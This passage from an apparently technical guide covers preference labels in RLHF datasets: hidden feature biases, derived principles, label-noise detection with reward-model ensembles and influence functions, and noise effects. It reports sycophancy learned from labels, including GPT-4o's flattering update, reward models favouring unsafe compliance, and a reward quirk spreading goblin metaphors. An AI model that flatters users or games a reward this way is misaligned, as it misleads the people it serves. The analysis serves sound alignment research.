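Some datasets contradict each other. Annotators for HH-RLHF tended to reject responses that complied with violent or illegal requests, whereas LMArena visitors tended to reject refusals. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response usually refused a toxic request correctly and the other complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the second. Jokes and informal language also did better on LMArena and Reddit than in HH-RLHF or PRISM. A developer who combines these datasets may unknowingly train on opposite preferences.

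A minority of annotators can also have preferences opposite to the average. Prose had the largest negative effect in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators preferred prose to lists.

These effects are correlations, so they don't show that a feature caused anyone's choice. For example, Community Alignment annotators tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability, probably because those responses didn't address the request. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one response suggested a black tuxedo and the other said that sustainability should come first. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any response that mentions sustainability, even when the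 user asked about it.

### How much the features explain

To test whether 32 features are enough to predict the labels, Movva and colleagues compared predictions from those features with an ordinary reward model's. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a predictor gives the first response a higher probability of winning in a pair it won than in a pair it lost. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where guessing scores 0.5.

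The average combines very different results. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features capture nearly everything the reward model learned. On HH-RLHF, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the features achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The HH-RLHF effects in the table may be real, but most of what a reward model learns from that dataset remains unexplained. One likely reason is that the features describe only the responses, not whether they suit their prompts.

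Changing the labels gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety items rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its scores on other skills stayed within the margin of error. With the original labels, the model had done far worse than the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. The experiment shows that these labels caused most of the problem, although it doesn't explain why LMArena's visitors chose as they did.

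### Turning labels into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives written principles from preference labels, whereas Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce labels. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes principles that could explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the method selects those with the highest number of correct labels minus incorrect ones. These principles form the "constitution". Findeis and colleagues test it by having a language model use it to label comparisons and counting how many of the original labels the model reproduces.

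One test used human preferences from AlpacaEval with every label reversed, to see whether the method could recover preferences that a language model would normally reject. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without any principles, and 66% with principles drawn from 65 other pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. The result therefore depends on how the judge interprets the principles and handles conflicts between them, as well as on the principles themselves.

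The method can also be used to look for unwanted preferences. Choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of LMArena votes, and choosing the one with a numbered list matched 62.3% of the votes where that principle applied. Each principle was tested alone, so some of the preference for lists could be a preference for length, as in the example with 1,000 pairs.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods using the ten leading features from each on five datasets. With length held fixed, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader and missed the LMArena preferences for formatting and unsafe responses. But they did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight principles and only four features remained significant when both sets were in the same regression. Using both methods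 may therefore reveal more than using either alone.

Principles are easier to read than a regression, which can make them seem more certain than they are. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may explain the same labels equally well, and that the annotators may not have had any of them in mind. *Democratic ICAI* gathers competing reasons for each choice by having several personas debate it. This may produce better candidate principles, but even a persuasive reason is still a guess about why the annotator made that choice.

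### Asking annotators for their reasons

A more direct approach is to ask people why they chose a response. HelpSteer2-Preference includes written explanations, and Wang and colleagues had a language model classify what 6,618 of them discussed:

| Subject | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
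| Stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour | 5.9% |
| Agreement with the user, or matching their style | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their guidelines focused annotators on substance. The explanations are weak evidence for this. Annotators had just rated both responses on the first five subjects in the table, so those words were fresh in their minds. Someone swayed by a friendly tone could sincerely write that the response was more helpful. The shares also depend on the counting method, since a keyword search found correctness in only 12.9% of explanations.

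As Wu's experiment with swapped choices suggests, an explanation can also be specific and sincere without describing what led to the choice.

Annotators' explanations do carry some information, however. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment with the features their method had found without using any explanations. In 60.4% of cases, the explanation mentioned at least one of the four features most active in that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. But the check counted a match whether the annotator liked or disliked the feature, so it shows only that people often mention something on which the responses differ.

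Applying the editing test for AI judges to people would give better evidence of what influences them, provided that different annotators see the original and edited versions. If removing a response's bullet points makes it win less often, formatting affected the annotators' choices, even if none of them mention it.

### When labels reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a slight preference for agreement in the labels can grow during training.

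Suppose that 55% of the time, annotators prefer a response that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing response scores 0.2 higher. If the language model starts out agreeing 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimum of RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by *e* to the power 0.2/0.1, or about 7.4, so the model would agree 65% of the time. Training normally stops before this point, but it still makes the model agree more often.

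The direction depends on how strong the preferences are as well as how often agreement wins. For example, a dataset might have ten pairs, each with one response that agrees and one that corrects. In nine of them, 55% of people prefer the agreeing response, so each pair adds 0.2 to the total log-odds for agreement. In the tenth, 90% prefer the correction, which subtracts 2.2. The average therefore favours correction, even though agreement wins nine of the ten pairs.

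Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

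They also suggest that labels will favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt chooses the response, because that person may share the mistaken belief. If this conjecture is right, it applies to LMArena votes and to thumbs-up ratings in chatbots.

### Learned preferences that reached users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

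The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. It released the update and began withdrawing it within days.

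The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well on both. The episode is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't publish a test of the ratings alone. The data also weren't comparisons in the sense used here, since a thumbs-up rates a single response.

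OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI traced the pattern to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". To find the cause, OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

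This is the same kind of test as the regression on length and formatting, applied to a reward signal instead of human labels. OpenAI could run it only after people had noticed the goblins and knew which words to look for.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded. OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and many of the examples it learned to imitate mentioned goblins. Model-written responses can also carry such a habit into preference datasets.

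## Finding wrong labels with reward models

Reward models can help people find individual wrong labels without reading every pair in a dataset, which matters because HH-RLHF alone has about 160,000 pairs. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so one wrong label usually has little effect on it if similar pairs have correct labels. If the trained model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, the label conflicts with most of what the model learned, so it is worth checking.

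When a single reward model's prediction differs from a label, as in the earlier check of five open datasets, this is weak evidence that the label is wrong, because the prediction may be wrong instead. Researchers have tried to get stronger evidence by combining several models, or by tracing a model's errors back to the comparisons that caused them.

### Training several models on the dataset

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a different group from the makers of HelpSteer, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the training data. For each pair, they calculated the mean and the spread (standard deviation) of the ten reward gaps:

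$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} d_m \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}(d_m-\hat\mu)^2}$$

Here *d_m* is the reward gap from model *m*.

| Mean gap | Spread | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | Small compared with the mean | The label conflicts with the rest of the dataset, so it may be wrong |
| Near zero | Small | The responses are about equally good by the dataset's usual standard |
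| Near zero | Large | The models disagree, so the scores say little about the label |
| Strongly positive | Small compared with the mean | The label fits the rest of the dataset |

The spread was generally smallest in the middle of the range of means and rose towards both ends, so a fixed limit on the spread would miss many of the most suspicious labels. One pair about how to study for a test had a mean of −5.86 and a spread of 0.75. Another pair, in which both responses asked what kind of running programme the user wanted, had a mean of 0.003 and a spread of 0.22. A third pair, in which the chosen response refused to reveal a singer's home address and the rejected one supplied it, had a mean of 9.16 and a spread of 0.99.

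About 25% of the pairs had a negative mean. To test whether the mean reflects label quality, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest means, 54% of those with means near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Random labels would match GPT-4's about half the time, so random noise alone doesn't explain the low agreement in the last group.

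They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest means did worse than guessing on the validation set. This confirms that the labels in those tenths follow a different pattern from the majority, but it doesn't show that they are mistakes, because annotators with a consistent minority taste would produce the same result.

A reward model trained on a wrong label may memorise it. The reward gap then becomes positive, and the method doesn't flag the error. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection but don't measure how often it happens. A developer can avoid the problem by splitting the dataset into ten parts and scoring each part with models trained on the other nine.

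This method doesn't help find errors that recur throughout the dataset. For example, all ten models can learn the HH-RLHF annotators' preference for responses with dead links, and may then flag labels that correctly reject such responses.

### Polling outside models

Yeh and colleagues used eight public reward models with high scores on RewardBench instead of training their own. Each model votes for the label if it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The table shows how many votes the HH-RLHF labels received.

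| Models supporting the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1–3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4–7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

To interpret the votes, three people judged 40 pairs from each group, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. For each pair, they said whether one response was better, both were good or both were bad, and explained their answer. The more votes the chosen response had, the more often a majority of the three also judged it better. They judged both responses bad in many harmlessness pairs from the two middle groups, which helps explain why the models split on them.

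Yeh and colleagues then looked for causes in three sets of problem cases: pairs with no supporting votes where the annotators also rejected the label, pairs where both responses were bad, and pairs the annotators disagreed on. They found six sources of unreliability.

| Source | Example | No votes, and annotators rejected the label | Both bad | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | The user wants date ideas other than board games, and the chosen response offers more board games | 64% | 0% | 2% |
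| Subjective request | One response suggests shopping, the other a zoo | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | One response answers, the other asks a follow-up question | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | Both give weak advice on cooling down, but some people find one good enough | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both | Both explain how to cheat in an exam | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | Both wander off the subject | 9% | 36% | 4% |

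In the table, the 64% is the share of examined cases in the no-vote group that were mistakes, though Yeh and colleagues later describe it as the share of human mistakes that fall in that group. It isn't the share of all no-vote labels that are wrong, because it leaves out cases where the annotators sided with the label or called the responses equal. Mislabelling could also be common among labels with one to three votes, a group more than twice as large.

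### Three pairs under three rules

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares several rules for deciding from reward model scores which labels to flag. One flags a label only if every outside model opposes it, and another flags it if more than half do. A third averages each label's reward gap across models trained on the dataset and flags the labels with the lowest 10–40% of averages. The example below uses a simpler version of the third rule, which flags any label whose average gap is negative.

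The first pair is the one about the dog's Christmas present. In the second, the long answer about eggs is labeled as better. In the third, someone asks about a medicine, and a refusal is labeled as better than a careful answer. All the reward gaps are invented.

| Pair | Reward gaps from eight models | Votes for the label | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −2.1, −1.8, −3.0, −2.4, −1.2, −2.7, −1.9, −2.5 | 0 | −2.2 | 0.5 |
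| Egg | 2.5, 1.5, 0.8, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.2, −0.5 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Medicine | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, −0.3, −2.2, −1.9 | 5 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

| Pair | All models oppose | Most models oppose | Negative mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Egg | Keep | Flag | Keep |
| Medicine | Keep | Keep | Flag |

Only the dog pair gets the same decision from all three rules. Five models give the egg pair small negative gaps, but three give it larger positive gaps, which pull the mean above zero. For the medicine pair, two strongly negative gaps outweigh five small positive ones. The large spread in both cases is a reason to have someone read the pair.

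Averaging the models' scores makes sense only if they are on similar scales, which is more likely for models trained in the same way. A public model whose scores are ten times larger than the others' could dominate the mean, whereas a vote gives every model the same weight. Flagging a fixed percentage of labels, such as 10%, marks that many as suspect even in a dataset with no errors, so the number of flags can't be used to estimate the noise rate.

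A flagged pair can also have a problem other than a wrong label. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that were flagged because most outside models disagreed with the label, and 50 that were not flagged. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Some of the flagged pairs had correct labels.

### Tracing errors to single comparisons

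Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how much a single training example changes a model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. The developer needs a small validation set *V* of comparisons with trusted labels. The influence of a training comparison *d* is the rate at which the loss on *V* would rise if *d* had slightly more weight in training:

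$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(V)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

The gradient ∇ℓ(*d*) is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss on *d* fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. ∇𝓛(*V*) is the same gradient for the trusted comparisons. The Hessian *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, and *H*⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which that loss curves less. With this sign convention, a positive influence means that learning from *d* makes the model worse on the trusted comparisons. Some papers use the opposite sign.

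Suppose a reward model has only two parameters, one for length and one for accuracy, and we ignore the curvature. If the validation gradient is (0.4, −0.2), putting less weight on length and more on accuracy would lower the loss on the trusted comparisons. A label that marks a long, inaccurate response as better might have the gradient (−0.5, 0.3). Its influence is −(0.4 × −0.5 + −0.2 × 0.3) = 0.26, so it is harmful. Reversing the label would reverse the gradient and give an influence of −0.26.

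Real reward models have far too many parameters for an exact calculation. Min and colleagues approximated *H*⁻¹ and compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, processing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours.

They tested the method on 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons after flipping 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses. The validation set contained only comparisons in which the shorter response was better. A flipped label had a higher influence than an intact one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for methods such as using the reward model's own confidence. For labels flipped to favour sycophantic responses, the figure was 71%. Fifty validation comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. Using validation comparisons from HelpSteer2 lowered the figure for length from 80% to 62%.

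People then checked original HH-RLHF labels that had not been deliberately flipped. Of the 100 labels with the most harmful influence on the concise validation set, 47 were wrong, 38 were correct and 15 were ties. In a random sample of 100, 13 were wrong, 69 were correct and 18 were ties. Wrong labels were therefore more than three times as common among those selected by influence, but automatically reversing all 100 would have made 38 correct labels wrong.

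Influence measures how useful a pair is to a particular model, not whether its label is correct. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated influence for DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and found that a pair which helps one model may harm another, whereas a label's correctness under a given standard doesn't depend on the model. Training on the pairs with the most helpful influence led to overfitting, while training on those in the middle third gave steadier improvement.

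These experiments used models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, but calculating influence still took up to ten hours. Calculating the model's own reward gap took minutes, and for the larger model the gap had a correlation of 0.67 with influence. This suggests the faster method finds many of the same pairs.

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) tested influence functions on 8,500 pairs of summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. Leaving the curvature out of the approximation made the method about as bad as random selection at finding harmful comparisons. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found in experiments with image labels that the exact definition of influence also affects how well it detects errors.

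A developer can also start from an unwanted behaviour instead of a validation set. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes an open model, OLMo 2, that began complying with some harmful requests after DPO when the request included a formatting instruction. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's internal activations for the new, compliant responses and the old refusals. They then searched 378,000 training pairs for those whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same way. The search cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge.

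In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. Goodfire says many of these pairs appear to be mislabelled. But in one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. That label could also be wrong, even though it discourages the behaviour under investigation. The method finds labels that cause a behaviour, but people must still decide which of them break the labelling policy.

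Some behaviours may not come from a small set of training examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested several methods for tracing behaviours to training examples. They used data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate responses. For most behaviours other than refusal, removing the examples these methods selected had no more effect than removing random ones.

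### When the models are wrong together

The eight reward models that Yeh and colleagues polled were far from independent, so their unanimous vote against a label is weaker evidence than it looks. Five had trained on HH-RLHF itself and six on UltraFeedback, and seven were built on either Llama 3 or Mistral. If each model were wrong on 20% of pairs and their mistakes were independent, all eight would oppose a correct label only about once in 400,000 pairs.

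The eight models' votes also look correlated. They averaged 82% accuracy on RewardBench. If they were equally accurate on HH-RLHF and made independent mistakes, all eight would support a correct label about 20% of the time. Instead, all eight supported 37% of all labels. Easy pairs probably explain some of this agreement, and shared training data and tendencies may explain some of the rest.

Picking the best models from a leaderboard doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they are more accurate, come from the same developer, or share a base architecture. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement within a committee can't by itself rank the errors that all its members share.

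*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, and found several shared biases. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a note of uncertainty. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred agreeing with it in 24–63% of cases, even though they had picked the right answer without the suggestion. A committee of such models could disagree with a correct label because the chosen response contradicts the user.

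Reward models share some biases but not all. Fein and colleagues found that an older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. These findings are a reason to combine models with different training histories, and to be cautious about trusting a unanimous vote.

Minority preferences are harder to protect, because a reward model can learn the majority's taste correctly and still flag the minority's labels as wrong. For example, reward models trained on the majority's choices in Community Alignment would tend to favor lists, and so flag labels from the minority who preferred prose. Before treating flagged labels as errors, a developer can check whether they come mostly from a few annotators or mostly involve one feature, such as formatting.

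### From flags to a noise rate

More than 25% of HH-RLHF labels had support from fewer than four models, but this isn't an estimate of the noise rate. Some flagged labels are right and some unflagged ones are wrong. A human check of every vote group can measure both:

1. Draw a random sample from each group, including the labels that all the models support.
2. Hide the labels and votes, and randomise the order of the responses, so that the checkers can't defer to an earlier judgment.
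3. Have several people apply the written standard, with options for a tie and for two bad responses.
4. Multiply each group's share of wrong labels by its share of the dataset, and add up the results.

The table does this with the HH-RLHF group sizes and invented results from 100 pairs per group, leaving ties aside for simplicity.

| Models supporting the label | Share of the dataset | Wrong labels in the sample | Contribution to the noise rate |
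|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 70% | 5.0 points |
| 1–3 | 18.7% | 35% | 6.5 points |
| 4–7 | 37.2% | 12% | 4.5 points |
| All eight | 37.1% | 3% | 1.1 points |
| Total | | | 17.1% |

The margin of error is about 3 points. The same check also measures how well each rule works, which Yeh and Li say they couldn't do without verified labels. In this example, flagging every label that most models oppose would find 67% of the errors, but only 45% of the flagged labels would be wrong. Flagging only the no-vote group would raise that share to 70%, but would find only 29% of the errors.

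Few real results exist on this scale. Yeh and colleagues used 40 pairs per group, which leaves a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points in each group. Min and colleagues' random sample suggests that 13% of HH-RLHF helpfulness labels are wrong, give or take 7 points, and that another 18% are ties. 21% of the helpfulness labels were flagged because they had fewer than four supporting votes. The 13% and 21% figures come from different checks, but they suggest that counting flags may overstate the number of wrong labels.

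Checkers make mistakes too. If their majority verdict is wrong on 7% of the pairs in a group, that group will seem to have about 7% wrong labels even when it has none. This matters most in the large groups with many supporting votes, where wrong labels are rare. An expert can settle the pairs on which the checkers and the label disagree, but should also review some on which they agree, since the checkers and the label may both be wrong.

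## Estimating what wrong labels do to the trained model

A developer can't work out how much worse the trained model will be from the error rate alone, such as the 17% in the invented audit above. The harm also depends on whether the errors fall at random or keep favouring the same feature. Random errors weaken what a model learns, but more data can make up for them. Errors that keep favouring a feature can teach the model the opposite of what the developer wants, and more data with the same errors then makes the model more confident in the wrong preference.

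### What random flips do to a preference

Let *p* be the share of careful annotators who prefer response A to response B, and suppose that accidents then reverse each label with probability *e*. The dataset records a win for A if the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. The recorded preference *q* is therefore:

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

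With *p* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.3, *q* is 0.62. A still wins most of the labels, so a reward model with enough data will rank A above B, but the score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *q* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½). Flips shrink every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor, and the preferred response stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip. The table shows how the same 80% preference changes as noise increases.

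| Labels flipped | Recorded preference | Score difference | Data needed for a close comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25× |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 100× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No amount is enough |

The last column is calculated from sampling error. When preferences are nearly even, the share of wins in *n* labels has a standard error of about 0.5/√*n*. If 55% of people prefer A, it takes 400 labels to put that share two standard errors above 50%. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers the expected share to 52% and raises the number of labels needed to 2,500. Flipping 40% lowers the share to 51% and raises the number to 10,000. In general, the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the fraction of labels flipped. Nobody collects 400 labels on one pair, but a reward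 model combines evidence from many similar pairs, so the same arithmetic applies roughly to the number of similar comparisons.

Flips also limit how large a score difference can become. Even if everyone prefers A, the recorded preference for A can't exceed 1 − *e*, so with 30% of labels flipped the score difference can't exceed 0.85. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by training a reward model on labels for a single pair in which one response was always better. The model's predicted preference settled near 80% with 20% of the labels flipped and near 60% with 40% flipped. The score difference shrinks most for strong preferences. With clean labels, a 99% preference gives a score difference 3.3 times as large as an 80% preference does, but with 30% of labels flipped it is only 1.7 times as large.

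A recorded preference of 62% can come from people who split 80 to 20 and had 30% of their labels flipped, or from people who split 62 to 38 and made no mistakes. A reward model trained on either set of labels would learn the same scores, so you can't tell from its scores how noisy the labels were.

### How much accuracy survives

Shen and colleagues tested reward models by flipping labels in four datasets. They used four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, all small and old by present standards. The table shows the percentage of peak test accuracy that each model kept with 30% of the training labels flipped.

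| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| LMArena | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant". The percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because guessing already gets half the answers right. If a model's peak accuracy is *A* and it keeps a share *s* of it, the share of its improvement over guessing that remains is:

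$$\frac{sA - 0.5}{A - 0.5}$$

Shen and colleagues plot the peak accuracies without listing them, so the next table applies the formula to three plausible values. It uses the lowest and highest percentages from their results.

| Peak accuracy | Accuracy after keeping 78.9% | Improvement that remains | Accuracy after keeping 95.4% | Improvement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 51.3% | 9% | 62.0% | 80% |
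| 70% | 55.2% | 26% | 66.8% | 84% |
| 75% | 59.2% | 37% | 71.6% | 86% |

A model that peaks at 63.4% accuracy and keeps 78.9% of that scores 50%, the same as guessing. Llama 2 7B therefore probably lost most of what it had learned from HH-RLHF, while the models trained on UltraFeedback kept most of what they had learned. The chat version of Llama 2 kept much more of its accuracy on HH-RLHF, perhaps because its earlier training had included part of that dataset. The table has only one figure for each combination, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

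Random errors in the test labels also affect raw accuracy, but not the share of improvement that remains. They pull measured accuracy towards 50%, just as flips pull preferences. If 13% of test labels are wrong, as Min and colleagues' sample suggested for HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, a model that is right 80% of the time will score only 72%. The share stays the same because these errors shrink the improvement over guessing by the same factor before and after the flips.

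Flipped labels also seem to do more harm than the loss of information alone would. Under the rule for close comparisons, a dataset with 30% noise is as informative as a clean one 16% of its size. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, depending on the base model. If flips only removed information, models trained on HH-RLHF with 30% noise should have kept roughly 95% of their accuracy, but they kept 79–93%. One possible reason is that a large network can memorise individual wrong labels. The rule also understates the harm from noise when preferences are clear.

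### Confidence and calibration

As the flip formula predicts, label noise moved the reward models' predicted preferences towards 50%. Accuracy doesn't measure this change, because a correct prediction counts the same at 51% confidence as at 99%. Predictions moved towards 50% fastest for HH-RLHF and LMArena, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with.

A reward model is well calibrated if responses to which it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. To measure this, Shen and colleagues sorted predictions into bins and compared each bin's average prediction with the share of wins:

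$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average prediction}_b - \text{share of wins}_b\big|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error, *n_b* is the number of predictions in bin *b*, and *n* is the total number of predictions. If the predictions in a bin average 90% but only 75% of those responses win, the bin's error is 15 points. Each pair must appear in both orders, because if the chosen response always came first, the first response would always win, and even a justified prediction of 60% would count as underconfident.

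Flipping 30% of the UltraFeedback labels lowered the calibration error on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was probably overconfident, and the noise happened to correct that. The same noise would make a well-calibrated model underconfident, so that it predicts 62% where careful annotators choose the response 80% of the time. Low calibration error also doesn't show that a model can tell which response is better, since a model that predicts 50% for every pair has a calibration error of zero. A developer should therefore read calibration error together with accuracy, and check whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

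### What happens to the language model

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on a language model with 770 million parameters that wrote summaries and dialogue. For each task, an 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels for pairs of the smaller model's responses. Gao and colleagues added noise to the labels, trained the smaller model with DPO, and had the same reward model compare its new responses with those from before DPO. They tested three kinds of noise:

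- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise reverses labels more often when the two scores are close.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before comparing them.

When noise was below 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. The trained model won more than half of its comparisons with 45% noise, but fewer than half with 50%.

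The factor 1 − 2*e* helps explain why the loss speeds up. The factor falls by 0.2 for every 10 percentage points of noise, so the first 10 points remove a fifth of the original signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all the signal that is left.

The effect on real datasets depends on how noisy they are. Gao and colleagues estimate real noise rates at 20–40%, which would put some datasets close to the steep part of the curve. But in their table, they count disagreement with a reward model or an AI judge as label error. Two of the entries, 26.3% for Stanford SHP and 34.8% for WebGPT, are just the shares of human choices that Cui and colleagues' reward model failed to predict.

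Later work has nevertheless repeated the range, and Wang, Liu and colleagues cite it as the usual noise rate of real preference data. If Min and colleagues' 13% is more typical and the errors are random, most datasets are on the flatter part of the curve.

### Why some datasets tolerate more noise

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses why the same noise rate harms some datasets more than others. The analysis covers two kinds of prompt that call for opposite one-token answers. The network represents each prompt as a list of numbers, and prompts of the same kind form a cluster.

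If the clusters are tight and far apart, Im and Li prove that the error rate stays near zero up to a noise level that approaches 50% as the dataset grows. With looser clusters, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2\,(1-2e)^2}$$

Here γ measures how tight the clusters are, and the expression omits logarithmic terms. The second factor is the one derived above for a single close comparison. Halving γ quadruples the data needed. The proof covers training that stops after a limited number of steps, which is closer to practice than assuming training reaches its optimum.

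Im and Li tested the theory on statements designed to reveal a model's tendencies. Llama 3.1 8B separated the two kinds of statement better when they concerned willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate) than when they concerned wanting to remove safety precautions. The distances between the cluster centres were 18.3 and 5.1 respectively. Accuracy began to fall at a higher noise rate for the first set than for the second. An instruction-tuned version separated both sets better and stayed accurate at higher noise rates, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both measures.

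Most preference datasets are far messier than this, with long responses that differ in many ways at once, so the theory doesn't give a tolerable noise rate for UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. It does suggest that training should tolerate more random label errors when the categories look clearly separate, such as safe and unsafe answers, than when the responses differ in fine points of style.

### Tests on newer models

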